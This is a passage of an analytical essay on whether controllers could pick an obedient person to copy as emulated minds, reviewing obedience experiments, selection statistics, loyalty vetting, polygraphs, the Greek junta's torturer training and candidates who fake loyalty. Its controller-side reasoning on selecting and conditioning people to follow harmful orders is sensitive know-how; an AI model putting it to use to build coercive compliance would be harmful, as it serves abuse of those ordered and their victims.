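Le and Caspar then put several possible influences into one statistical model. Respect for authority still predicted fewer refusals. Someone one standard deviation higher on it refused about 0.29 standard deviations less, other things being equal. Right-wing authoritarianism was no longer a significant predictor. It may still matter, because both questionnaires measure deference to authority, and when two measures overlap this much, which one appears to have most of the effect may be almost arbitrary. People who felt more responsible for what they had done also refused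 more, but they rated their responsibility after the last shock, so low ratings may partly have been excuses for obeying.

These findings are exploratory. Le and Caspar designed the study to test whether identifying with the experimenter makes people obey, and afterwards searched the many other questionnaires for links to obedience, including those on patriotism, satisfaction with life, symptoms of depression and belief in group hierarchy. The correlations with both authority measures remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The result from the model is less secure, because one at least that strong would turn up about 4% of the time if respect for authority had no real effect, and the researchers had some freedom in choosing what to include in the model.

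Half of the participants played the victim first and filled in these questionnaires before giving any shocks, so their answers can't have been an attempt to justify what they had done. This is an advantage over the game-show study.

Earlier work also makes the result more believable. Elms and Milgram found higher authoritarianism among obedient Americans in the 1960s. According to Psychology Rocks, a 2010 study by Dambrun and Vatiné found that less authoritarian people were more likely to object and withdraw in a virtual simulation of Milgram's experiment. The link between obedience and right-wing politics in the French study is consistent with these findings. Bègue and colleagues mention some studies that found no link between authoritarianism and obedience, but no other trait has a comparable record across decades, countries and procedures.

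Controllers would still need to know which authority an authoritarian person respects. The questionnaires measure deference to *established* authority, and in the experiments that authority was a scientist or a television host whose role nobody present disputed. A devout traditionalist might obey a lawful government for decades and then refuse to obey the people who overthrew it. A candidate's score would therefore be most useful to controllers whose right to give orders the candidate already accepts.

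### Other traits and null results

Researchers have tested many more traits than have turned out to predict obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski list extraversion, trust in other people, social intelligence, religiousness and the need for clear answers, among others. If researchers tested 20 traits that had nothing to do with obedience, at least one would look significant about 64% of the time. Bègue and colleagues add that some of the older studies did not meet basic standards of measurement. A single positive result about hostility or trust, from one small group, is therefore very weak evidence.

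Other studies found no traits that predicted obedience. In an experiment by Bocchiaro and colleagues, for example, no standard personality measure distinguished people who complied with an unethical request from those who did not.

The evidence on neuroticism is also mixed. It had no relation to obedience in the game-show study. In *Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience*, Zeigler-Hill, Southard and Archer told 33 students to give someone blasts of noise. The most reluctant students were those who were low in neuroticism and reported the most unpleasant feelings during the session. People who are rarely upset may take sudden distress as a sign that something is wrong, while people who are often upset may have learned to ignore it. With only 33 students, the pattern could be due to chance. If it is real, copies of an anxious template might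 obey their controllers but be miserable while doing so.

### Obedience and the traits people value

If the French results are right, being conscientious and agreeable makes people somewhat more willing to hurt a stranger when an authority tells them to. Few employers would reject an applicant for having these traits. Bègue and colleagues note that the traits go with better mental health, school results and parenting, and with less aggression, and that conscientious people live longer.

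This finding is uncomfortable for critics of obedient armies and bureaucracies, because keeping sadists out of uniform might not prevent atrocities. Many kind and diligent people would remain who carry out harmful orders because they dislike letting others down. Some of the people who refuse may be difficult to work with. Bègue and colleagues suggest that activism which disrupts ordinary life may express a disposition that a society needs at critical moments.

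The finding suggests that controllers could select for good work and obedience at the same time, which would be more convenient for them. But most of the people they would consider scanning have succeeded in demanding careers, and many are probably conscientious already. If nearly every candidate scores high on conscientiousness, the score does little to help controllers tell who would obey.

It is also unclear whether these traits produce obedience as such. The game-show participants had agreed to play and knew the rules, and one of the host's set phrases was that the rules required them to continue. A conscientious person may have felt bound to finish the game, but the same sense of duty might lead that person to refuse an order to harm prisoners if the rulebook forbade it. Agreeable participants could see the host but only hear the victim. If both had been in the room, the wish to avoid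 upsetting people would have been a reason both to obey and to refuse.

Controllers could test this by giving the same people some orders that follow the rules and some that break them. If conscientious people obeyed more in both cases, the trait would be a good sign of general obedience. If they obeyed only when the order followed the rules, selecting for the trait would give controllers a template who works hard under a legal code and may refuse to break it. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

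### How long the traits last

A template chosen for a trait is useful only while the copies keep that trait, and a copy that ran without interruption could live through decades of experience. Adult personality is fairly stable, and Bègue and colleagues rely on this when they assume that personality scores measured eight months after the game show also describe the participants at the time of the show. But people on average become somewhat more agreeable and conscientious between early adulthood and middle age, and individuals can change in either direction.

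Even moderate personality change would weaken a prediction of obedience. Suppose conscientiousness today correlates at 0.34 with obedience today and, to pick an illustrative figure, at 0.6 with conscientiousness 30 years from now. If obedience depends on the trait in the same way throughout, today's conscientiousness score would correlate with obedience in 30 years at only 0.34 × 0.6, or about 0.20.

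The usual measure of stability can also mislead controllers. Psychologists often report whether people keep their rank in a group, such as whether the most conscientious person at 30 is still the most conscientious at 60. Everyone in the group could become much less obedient over those years and still keep the same rank. Controllers with a million copies of one person would care how much that person changes, and they can't learn that from a high correlation between ranks.

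Studies of ageing humans also don't show whether a copy's personality would stay stable. People's jobs, marriages, friends and bodies may help keep their personalities steady, and a copy might lose all of these when it starts running. Controllers who kept restarting copies from the saved scan would largely avoid this problem. They could not assume that a questionnaire designed for humans would still predict obedience in copies that ran longer.

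## How much compliance a weak predictor can buy

If scores on a test correlate at 0.34 with obedience, the higher scorer of two ordinary candidates is the more obedient one only about 61% of the time, so the test is of little use for choosing between them. It is much more useful to controllers who can pick the highest scorer out of 1,000 people, but the chance that this person will obey an order also depends heavily on how many people in general would obey it.

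### A threshold model

Suppose that people's tendency to obey follows a bell curve, and that a person obeys an order if their tendency is above that order's threshold. The threshold is low for orders that most people obey and high for orders that most people refuse.

Employers have long used a similar model, which Taylor and Russell published in 1939. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to personnel selection software, gives an example in which half of all applicants would do a job well. If the employer hires the fifth of applicants who score highest on a test that correlates at 0.35 with performance, about 70% of those hired will do well.

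That figure is an average over everyone hired. Controllers choosing one template need the probability for a single person whose score they know:

P(obey) = Φ((r·x + t) / √(1 − r²))

- *x* is the candidate's test score, measured in standard deviations above the average. (In a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.)
- *r* is the correlation between the test score and the tendency to obey.
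- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.
- *t* is Φ⁻¹(base rate of obedience), where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. It is positive if most unselected people obey and negative if most refuse.
- √(1 − r²) is the standard deviation of the tendency to obey among people with the same test score.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

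When 1,000 candidates take a test, the top scorer is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose scores correlate with obedience at *r* = 0.34, as conscientiousness did in the French game-show study. That candidate's expected tendency to obey is then 0.34 × 3.24, or 1.10, standard deviations above average, about a third of their lead on the test.

In the first version of Milgram's experiment, 65% of people obeyed, which makes *t* 0.39. Adding this to 1.10 gives 1.49. The standard deviation of obedience among people with the same test score is 0.94, so the formula divides 1.49 by 0.94 to get 1.58. Φ(1.58) is about 94%.

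The table repeats the calculation for harder orders and for correlations of 0.11 and 0.54, the ends of the 95% interval in the game-show study.

| People who obey without selection | r = 0.11 | r = 0.34 | r = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 31% | 61% | 86% |
| 10% | 18% | 42% | 71% |

The lower base rates are realistic. In Milgram's experiments, 22.5% obeyed after the experimenter left and 10% obeyed after two colleagues refused. With a base rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.34, selection triples the chance of copying someone who obeys, but the controllers still have a 39% chance of copying someone who refuses.

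Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates helps less than the last. At the 65% base rate and a correlation of 0.34, the best of 10 candidates would have an 83% chance of obeying, the best of 100 a 91% chance and the best of 1,000 a 94% chance. Controllers who could find only 100 willing and capable people would therefore lose a few percentage points compared with those who could find 1,000.

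Changing the situation can raise compliance as much as selection can. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, volunteers refused 43% of the orders to give a shock when Caspar offered no reason, and 20% when Caspar gave a scientific one. Raising compliance from 57% to 80% by selection alone, using a predictor that has a correlation of 0.34 with compliance, would require choosing the highest scorer from about 18 candidates.

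### Fifty orders instead of one

A template who has a 94% chance of obeying one order may have a much smaller chance of obeying fifty. If each decision were independent, the chance of obeying all fifty would be 0.94^50, or about 5%. If obedience were a fixed disposition and every order were alike, someone who obeyed the first would obey them all, and the chance would stay at 94%.

Both extremes are unrealistic. People have lasting dispositions, so someone who has obeyed ten orders is more likely than a stranger to obey the eleventh. But people's moods change, they learn what their actions have done, and orders differ. In a simple middle case, half of the variation the test leaves unexplained is stable and the other half changes with each order. The chance of obeying fifty orders in a row is then about 50%.

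Even if dispositions were completely fixed, a selected person's chance of obeying every order would fall below 94% if one order were much worse than the rest. If 65% of people would obey each of 49 orders and 20% would obey the fiftieth, the selected person's chance of obeying all fifty could be no higher than their 61% chance of obeying the fiftieth.

Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says “No!”*, ordered 56 civilians in a brain scanner to send someone a mildly painful shock, 80 times in each of two runs. Fourteen people refused more than 90% of the orders in both runs, while three people in one run and one in the other never refused. Many others obeyed some orders and refused others, and people generally behaved similarly in both runs. Refusal rates varied too much for everyone to have made independent decisions with the same chance of refusing. Because many people both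 obeyed and refused, it also can't be true that everyone had a fixed disposition and treated all the orders alike.

Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, repeated the task with 53 officer cadets from Belgium's military academy. The cadets had chosen a career of following orders and refused less often than the civilians, but every one of them refused at least once.

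These results probably exaggerate how often people would refuse a real superior. The researchers told both groups that they did not have to follow the instructions, because nobody in the pilot studies had disobeyed. Pilot participants later said they hadn't dared to disobey in a hospital.

The civilian study also shows why counting shocks can be misleading. Five people gave shocks in more than 80% of the trials where the experimenter told them *not* to. Participants earned five cents per shock, which may be why. A controller who looked only at the orders to shock would have counted these five among the most obedient participants.

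People may be less consistent when the tasks differ. In *How often do you cheat?*, Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024) gave 63 students three chances to exaggerate their performance for money, in a picture puzzle, a throwing task and a test of strength. Eight students were honest every time, ten were dishonest every time, and 45 were honest only some of the time. These counts are close to what we would expect if the students had decided independently each time, at the average rate of dishonesty the counts imply, since about eight or nine would then have been honest throughout and about seven dishonest throughout.

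Leisge and colleagues conclude that the amount of cheating was stable across tasks, but their test found only no significant evidence that it varied more than slightly, which is weak evidence of stability in a group this small. Cheating also differs from obeying, but the result is still a reason not to assume that someone who obeys one kind of order will obey another.

### Assumptions that may fail

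The 94% figure assumes that the relation between score and obedience stays linear up to the most extreme candidate. No obedience experiment has had enough participants to check this, so the most conscientious person in a thousand might be more or less obedient than the formula predicts.

The French questionnaire probably could not have identified such a person. Conscientiousness scores in Bègue and colleagues' sample averaged 4.25, with a standard deviation of 0.58. If answers ran from 1 to 5, as the averages suggest, the highest possible score was 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The formula gives 81% at that score. To reach 94%, controllers would need a questionnaire that distinguishes very conscientious people from extremely conscientious ones and still correlates at 0.34 with obedience.

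Candidates with successful careers may also differ less in conscientiousness than the people psychologists tested. This narrower spread, called range restriction, would lower the correlation among them. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that the amount of narrowing depends on how the earlier selection worked. Hiring the top half of applicants on a test reduces the standard deviation of their scores on that test by 40%. Hiring the top half on another measure that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less usually reduces it by no more than 10%.

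If career success had narrowed the spread of conscientiousness among the candidates by 10%, the correlation between conscientiousness and obedience would fall from 0.34 to about 0.31, and the most conscientious of 1,000 candidates would still have about a 93% chance of obeying. Range restriction alone would therefore do little harm. A more serious problem would arise if conscientiousness related differently to obedience in, say, senior engineers than in the Parisians who took part in the game show.

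The 0.34 also only approximates the *r* in the formula. It is a rank correlation, which compares people's order on the questionnaire with their order on the highest shock they gave. Most participants went to the end and so tied for first place. Because of these ties, the ranking misses differences in how firmly people would have obeyed, which tends to make the correlation too low. If the shock data recorded only whether each person went to the end, a standard correction would raise 0.34 to about 0.47, and the predicted compliance from 94% to 98%.

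The small size of the French study may have had the opposite effect. In Caspar's 2021 experiment, with 179 people, the questionnaire measures that best predicted refusal were respect for authority and concern for purity, with correlations of -0.26 and -0.30. Correlations of that size would give controllers about 90% and 92% compliance. So 94% is plausible for an order that most people obey, but nobody has tested the prediction on the kind of person controllers would choose.

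### What the best hiring tests achieve

Hiring is a useful comparison because psychologists have spent decades testing which selection methods predict job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average correlations with job performance for many of these methods. The last two columns below show how often the best of 1,000 candidates would obey if a test predicted obedience as well as these methods predict job performance.

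| Method | Correlation with job performance | Obeys, if 65% do without selection | Obeys, if 20% do without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests combined | 0.61 | 99.9% | 92% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 97% | 72% |
| Questions about a person's past, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.38 | 96% | 66% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 93% | 57% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.21 | 86% | 43% |
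| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 73% | 27% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions. This is the best single predictor of job performance on average, but its correlation with performance varies widely between settings. Eighty percent of the correlations fall between 0.18 and 0.66, so an employer can't assume that its own interviews will match the average.

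These figures are lower than those psychologists long accepted. Correlations measured among current employees can be too low because of range restriction, so researchers adjusted them upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had often taken the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants, where the restriction can be large, and applied it to studies of current employees, where it is usually small. Correcting this lowered the estimates for many methods by 0.10 to 0.20. The estimate for intelligence tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and a later analysis of studies from this century put it at 0.23.

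Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but say that the effect would be large only if employers had hired very selectively, using a method that correlated at more than 0.70 with the test under study. They think few of the studies met these conditions. If Oh, Le and Roth are right, the correlations in the table are somewhat too low.

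There is reason to doubt the French result. Conscientiousness correlates with job performance at only 0.21 on average, even though diligence is obviously relevant to doing a job well. It would be surprising if a short list of adjectives read over the telephone really predicted people's willingness to give electric shocks better than conscientiousness predicts job performance.

If only 20% of people would obey an order, controllers would need a test that correlates with obedience at about 0.74 to be 99% confident that the top scorer among 1,000 candidates would obey it. That is well above the 0.61 correlation with job performance from combining six hiring tests. Psychologists could also check those tests against the performance of people already doing the job, but controllers would have little to check an obedience test against, because few people ever receive an order to do something seriously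 wrong.

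## What loyalty vetting can and cannot detect

When armies, police forces and intelligence services choose people for sensitive work, they usually supplement questionnaires by investigating candidates' pasts, interviewing them and people who know them, and monitoring them after they start. These methods are best at uncovering facts that candidates have hidden, such as debts, a drug habit or payments from a foreign government. They are much worse at predicting whether a sincerely loyal person would carry out an order unlike any they have received.

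### The usual methods

Background investigators check a candidate's police record, finances, foreign contacts and past jobs, and talk to people who know the candidate. They may find a conviction or a false degree, but if the candidate has never received a seriously wrong order, there is no refusal for them to find. Edward Snowden had passed a background investigation and held a top-secret clearance when, in 2013, he leaked documents about American surveillance because he thought it was wrong.

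Structured interviews are good at predicting job performance, but psychologists have no record of who obeyed terrible orders, so they can't check whether interviews predict that kind of obedience. Asking about loyalty also shows the candidate which answer is likely to get the job.

In May 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, told agencies to ask applicants for most jobs how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Critics called the question a loyalty test, the office said applicants could leave it blank, and trade unions challenged it in court. According to press reports that year, interviewers asked some candidates for senior intelligence and law enforcement posts whether Donald Trump had won the 2020 election.

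An essay praising an executive order shows that the applicant knows what the government wants and is willing to write it down. No agency has published evidence that such essays predict what people do in office. The essay question may still change who works for the government, because people who object to it may not apply.

Integrity tests ask about theft, rule-breaking and attitudes to dishonesty. Employers designed them to predict problems such as stealing and absence. For controllers, a high score could even be a bad sign, because an honest person may refuse an order to falsify a report.

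Informants can report what candidates say when they think no official is listening. But people who suspect an informant is present guard their words, and some informants invent accusations against rivals.

Probation lets an employer see what people do instead of what they claim. It reveals little about how they would respond to orders that don't come up during the trial period, and a patient infiltrator can behave well until it ends. Continuous monitoring is harder to wait out because it has no end date. US agencies have largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years with automated checks that alert them to a new arrest or bankruptcy, but these checks would miss someone who quietly stops believing in the government.

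Nobody knows how often these methods fail, because an institution learns about the disloyal people it missed only if they later give themselves away.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the recording whether the person is lying. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the evidence on polygraph screening, particularly for the Department of Energy's laboratories. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), its report, uses an invented example to explain why polygraph screening is a poor way to find a few disloyal people among many loyal ones.

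In the example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph is more accurate than the evidence supports. If examiners compared the recordings of a random spy and a random loyal employee, the spy's would look more suspicious 90% of the time. Examiners must still decide how suspicious a recording has to look before they fail someone.

| Result | Examiners fail anyone moderately suspicious | Examiners fail only the most suspicious |
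|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, examiners catch most of the spies, but only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the second, they accuse few loyal employees but miss eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

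Controllers looking for a single template would have an easier task than the Department of Energy, because they would need only one person from the 8,394 who passed, two of whom are spies. They could reject all 1,606 people who failed without working out which were spies, and they might not care that this is unfair to the loyal ones. Choosing at random from those who passed would cut the risk of picking a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200.

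The same error rates would matter far more if most candidates were unsuitable. If 8,000 of the 10,000 would refuse a certain order, 1,600 refusers and 1,680 obedient people would pass, so the controllers would have a 49% chance of choosing a refuser.

Even that is too optimistic, because a polygraph can at best detect a lie, such as a spy's denial that he is a spy, and people often don't know whether they would obey. When Milgram asked people how far they themselves would go in his experiment, nobody expected to go above 300 volts (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, *Shock Treatment*, 2015). A candidate asked whether he would obey could likewise answer honestly and be wrong.

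The evidence for the polygraph is also weak. The council estimated its accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Only four simulated screening. Asking whether someone has ever been disloyal is vaguer than asking whether they took a particular file. People can also deliberately alter every reaction the machine records. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

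The council did think polygraph screening might deter some people from spying or applying, and lead others to confess. These benefits depend on people believing the machine works. In 2006 the Department of Energy stopped screening staff with the polygraph unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies still use it, and the press reported in July 2025 that FBI examiners had asked senior staff whether they had criticised the bureau's director.

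### How the Greek junta made torturers

The military government that ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974 turned ordinary conscripts into torturers. *The Education of a Torturer* (Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros, 1986) draws on the court testimony of 21 former soldiers from the ESA, the military police, and on Haritos-Fatouros's interviews with 16 of them after their trials. The study found no record of delinquent or disturbed behaviour before the men entered the army.

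Officers first chose recruits who were physically strong and came from anticommunist families. Once the men were serving, officers looked for those who were aggressive, intelligent and discreet, and who would inform on their comrades. A former torturer said that a man also had to follow orders blindly.

Training began with beatings, exhausting runs and an oath of obedience that the men swore on their knees. Instructors told them that they belonged to an elite and that prisoners were "worms". Some recruits then carried food to prisoners, stood guard while older soldiers tortured prisoners, and struck a few blows when told to. Later they joined group beatings, and finally their commander, without warning, put them in charge of prisoners. Men who extracted confessions got leave and other privileges, while those who helped prisoners risked becoming prisoners themselves.

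Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros conclude that this training can lead decent people to torture. In an interview with Daly (1992), *The ordinary people who are capable of evil*, Haritos-Fatouros went further, saying she thought everyone had a breaking point. She also said that regimes selected carefully, avoiding sadists, who might lose control, and seeking educated young people with a record of obeying parents, teachers and priests. Only one of the soldiers she interviewed thought torture was justified, and the ESA had not selected him. She suspected he was not always willing to obey.

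These interviews can't show how much selection mattered, because they don't reveal what the rejected recruits would have done with the same training. Suppose officers chose 100 of 1,000 recruits and trained only those 100, and 50 became torturers. If half of the other 900 would also have become torturers after training, selection made no difference. If only one in twenty would have, 100 recruits picked at random would have produced nine or ten torturers, so selection raised the number about fivefold. Nobody has figures for the men who failed or avoided each stage.

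Other evidence suggests that future torturers are hard to identify by character. Collard (2023), in *‘Nothing is Lost, Everything is . . . Transferred’*, reports that in most research, personality and background alone did not distinguish people who will torture from those who won't. Some of this research is weak. Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros cite a 1976 study in which experts on ink-blot tests could not tell the results of eight Nazi war criminals from those of eight Americans. But some of the Americans were severely disturbed, and the experts judged equal numbers in both groups to be well adjusted, so the test may have been bad at detecting anything.

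Social background was certainly not enough to make an officer a torturer. Amnesty International's 1977 report on the torturers' trial describes officers who had grown up poor and resented privileged prisoners, but adds that very many officers with similar backgrounds took no part in torture. Most of those officers were never in charge of an ESA cell, so this doesn't show whether they would have refused.

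Controllers using the Greek method could train a copy and then save its new state as a template, but the method might not produce lasting loyalty. The Greek soldiers lived in constant fear of punishment and of each other, and at the trial one of them dismissed his former officers' beliefs as "crazy ideas". Many led normal lives away from the camp. One of the cruellest sang songs against the dictatorship in cafés with his girlfriend's friends, who opposed the regime, before returning to work. An informant who heard him might have reported him as disloyal, although he did everything the regime asked of him.

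### Nuclear launch officers

The US Air Force has to choose missile crews who will obey a launch order, which no crew has ever received. The Personnel Reliability Program covers them and other military staff who work with nuclear weapons. Before certifying someone, an official reviews their security investigation, medical history and service record, and interviews them. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for signs of unreliability, such as heavy drinking, drug use, serious debt or mental illness. The rules also call for a positive attitude towards nuclear weapons duty.

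The program is worth having because it can remove people who might be drunk or careless around a warhead. It provides much less evidence about what sober and careful people would do if they had to launch. Certification also doesn't guarantee that people will follow ordinary rules. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

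In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training as a missile officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president and was therefore lawful. The Air Force replied, in effect, that he did not need to know. It took him off the course, and a board later recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership.

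The Air Force removed Hering for asking about an order, though he had not refused one. It has no way to find out whether he would have turned his key, or how many other officers had the same doubt and kept quiet. Punishing him for asking probably made later interviews less informative, because trainees could see what had happened to someone who spoke openly.

The Air Force also protects itself against individual refusals by spreading the task among many people. Two officers must turn their keys together in each launch centre, and a squadron has five centres, any two of which can launch its missiles. If each officer independently had a 5% chance of refusing, and crews who refused did nothing to stop the others, at least two centres would launch 99.96% of the time. If all ten were copies of one person and behaved alike, they would launch 95% of the time. Controllers who staffed a missile force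 with copies would therefore have to rely much more on vetting than the Air Force does.

### Whether loyalty produces obedience

Controllers might hope that a candidate who is truly devoted to them will also do what they say. Engaged followership, the theory that people obey because they identify with an authority and its purpose, gives them some reason for this hope. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's participants were not obeying blindly. They heard the experimenter appeal to science and the learner beg to stop, and they followed the one they identified with more. (This is Alexander Haslam, not Nick Haslam, whose team reanalysed Milgram's data.)

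The theory explains why the prod "You have no other choice" worked so badly. An experimenter who asks for help with the research treats the participant as a partner, while one who gives an order treats him as a subordinate. In *Shock Treatment*, Alexander Haslam and his co-authors had 14 professional actors develop characters and play them in versions of Milgram's experiment without knowing the details in advance. Of the ten who heard that prod, nine stopped at once.

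The actors also rated how far they had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. The more they identified with the experimenter relative to the learner, the higher the shocks they gave, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 14 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.84. Taken separately, identification with the learner had a significant correlation with shock level of -0.59, while the correlation for identification with the experimenter was 0.36 and not statistically significant. If these results are right, candidates' attachment to the people they would have to harm may matter more than their attachment to the controllers.

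In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith had earlier looked for the same pattern in Milgram's own results. They asked modern observers to read descriptions of the versions of the experiment and estimate how strongly each would make participants identify with the experimenter or the learner. More people had obeyed in the versions where observers expected closer identification with the experimenter. But the observers were social psychologists and psychology students who knew they were judging Milgram's research.

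Experiments give mixed support. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports online studies in which people were asked to choose insulting words to describe groups in 30 photographs, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family in a park. In the first study, 198 postgraduates completed an average of 22.8 photographs when they thought they were helping neuroscience and 18.1 when they thought they were helping social science. A second study with 396 people also found a difference, but a third with 382 did not. The researchers suggest that the pandemic had made social science look more important by then, and they may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

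Grzyb and Dolinski object that clicking on an insult is nothing like hurting a person while an authority insists on it. They also note that, in the version of Milgram's experiment where the learner complains of heart trouble, the observers thought participants would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. That should have made most people refuse, yet more than 60% continued to the final shock. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because observers' ratings could put the versions in the right order without showing exactly where most people start to refuse.

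They also object that participants were too distressed to have been committed followers, but Haslam and Reicher say that participants identified with both sides and suffered because they had to choose. Grzyb's finding that people obeyed just as much when the study was for commercial marketing is a more serious problem for the theory. Its defenders could reply that people may identify with any project that seems worthwhile, but they would then need to say in advance which projects people will not identify with.

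Le and Caspar tested the theory with real shocks. They gave their 70 participants in Ghent a 14-item questionnaire about how closely they identified with the experimenter, and split them at the median score. The two halves refused orders to give shocks about equally often. This result was about five times as likely if identification made no difference as under the alternative the researchers considered.

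This is good evidence against a large effect, but the study had limits. The "low" group still scored an average of 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, so few participants can have felt hostile or indifferent towards the experimenter. With about 35 people in each half, the study could also have missed a difference of around ten percentage points in refusal rates. The comparison tested only identification with the experimenter, but the theory depends on whether people identify more with the experimenter or with the victim.

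Participants also answered the questions about the experimenter after giving shocks, because Le and Caspar reasoned that people need to meet an authority before they can identify with it. If obeying had made people feel closer to the experimenter, this timing should have created a link between identification and obedience even if none existed beforehand. They found no link, so the timing is unlikely to explain their result.

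Haslam and Reicher have not published as detailed a reply to these newer findings as they did to an earlier criticism. Other researchers had found that, when interviewed, few of Milgram's participants said they had acted out of commitment to science, and many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher (2018) replied in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that the interviews had put people on the defensive, and that trusting the experimenter is itself a sign of shared identity.

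Shared identity may well lead to trust, but people also trust pilots and surgeons with whom they feel no special bond. If every reason for trusting an authority counts as identification, the theory becomes very hard to disprove and less useful for vetting. A participant who continues because he trusts the experimenter to prevent serious harm may stop when he learns that the harm is real, and a test of how much he likes the experimenter would not reveal this.

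The strongest argument for the theory is that shared purpose can make people more willing to do harm, especially when they care little about the victim. There is much less evidence that asking people how attached they are to an authority would identify those who would obey it. In Le and Caspar's study, right-wing authoritarianism predicted obedience better than attachment to the person giving the orders did.

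### Candidates who fake loyalty

All of these methods become less reliable when candidates want to deceive their testers. Volunteers in a psychology experiment gain little by faking obedience, but someone who wanted to sabotage a regime would gain a great deal by becoming its template, because every copy would start out as a saboteur.

Choosing the highest scorer from a large group makes faking more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people take a loyalty test, and 50 of them can raise their scores by one standard deviation by giving the answers the controllers want. Only 5% of the candidates are fakers, but the top scorer has about a 50% chance of being one. If they can raise their scores by 1.5 standard deviations, the chance is about 82%. Testing more people would make the problem worse, because honest candidates rarely reach the very highest scores.

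Many fakers would simply want the money, the status or the chance to live on as copies, and most would not be saboteurs. They might obey as often as anyone else, but the controllers would lose the advantage they wanted from the test.

Controllers could give more weight to sacrifices that are hard to fake, such as years of dangerous service. But ambitious people also make sacrifices if they expect a large enough reward. Someone who served a ruler faithfully for twenty years in order to rise may have no further reason to serve once their copies are in charge of the army.

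### Loyalty to a cause that the ruler betrays

Some of the most loyal people disobey *because* they are loyal. Haslam and Reicher give the example of Adolf Eichmann, who worked out many of the practical details of the Holocaust himself. He confronted and disobeyed his superiors, above all the SS leader Heinrich Himmler, when he thought they were not committed enough to exterminating the Jews. Eichmann would have scored very high on a test of devotion to the Nazi cause, but the test would not have predicted that he would defy Himmler.

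The Greek colonels had the same problem with their fellow officers. Most Greek army cadets came from conservative, nationalist families, and their training strengthened those views, which gave them reason to support a right-wing military government. But many senior officers were loyal to the king, and some joined his failed attempt to overthrow the colonels in December 1967. Navy officers with royalist sympathies rebelled in 1973.

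The colonels arrested some royalist officers and forced others to retire, and many more left by choice. Amnesty International cites American estimates that by 1970 the top four ranks had lost 47% of their officers in the army, 52% in the navy and 95% in the air force. Cadet selection had produced officers loyal to a conservative Greece, but not all of them thought the colonels represented it.

Copies could make this conflict harder to manage. A human follower may accept each of the ruler's new policies and forget the old ones, but a copy restarted from a saved scan has the loyalties the template had on the day of the scan. In August 1939, for instance, Stalin signed a pact with Hitler after years in which communist parties had called fascism their greatest enemy. Some communists left their parties in disgust, and others gradually came to defend the pact. If Stalin had staffed his police with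 copies of a devoted anti-fascist scanned in 1938, each new copy would have had to learn about the pact. He could have hidden it only from copies whose work didn't require knowing who the enemy was.

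## Whether conscience can be predicted in advance

Controllers could try to screen out candidates who would refuse an order, instead of looking for loyal ones. Nobody has shown that this works. People are poor judges of what they would do, and most of what historians and psychologists know about refusers comes from studying them after they refused. Researchers have found brain activity associated with refusing but have not been able to use it to predict who will refuse.

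### What people expect of themselves

The easiest test is to ask people what they would do. *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco and Reitler, 2025) had 414 adults read a first-person account of Milgram's experiment and predict when they and the average person would stop. Participants answered on a dial from 1 (stopping after the first shock) to 31 (obeying to the end). They put themselves at about 7 and the average person at about 12, according to Neuroscience News' *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure*. Those settings correspond to 105 and 180 volts on Milgram's machine, but nobody in the first version of his experiment stopped before 300 volts.

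The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that 65% of Milgram's volunteers had obeyed completely. These participants expected more obedience from the average person than the other half did, but not significantly more from themselves.

Self-predictions could still help controllers if everyone made the same mistake. If every candidate expected to stop 200 volts earlier than they really would, the one who expected to go furthest would still be the most obedient. This study can't show whether they do, because none of its participants later took part in a real obedience experiment. The university press release that Neuroscience News reprinted is therefore misleading when it calls conscientiousness a predictor of "actual obedience", since the study can only have linked it to the obedience people expected of themselves.

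### Refusing an unethical request

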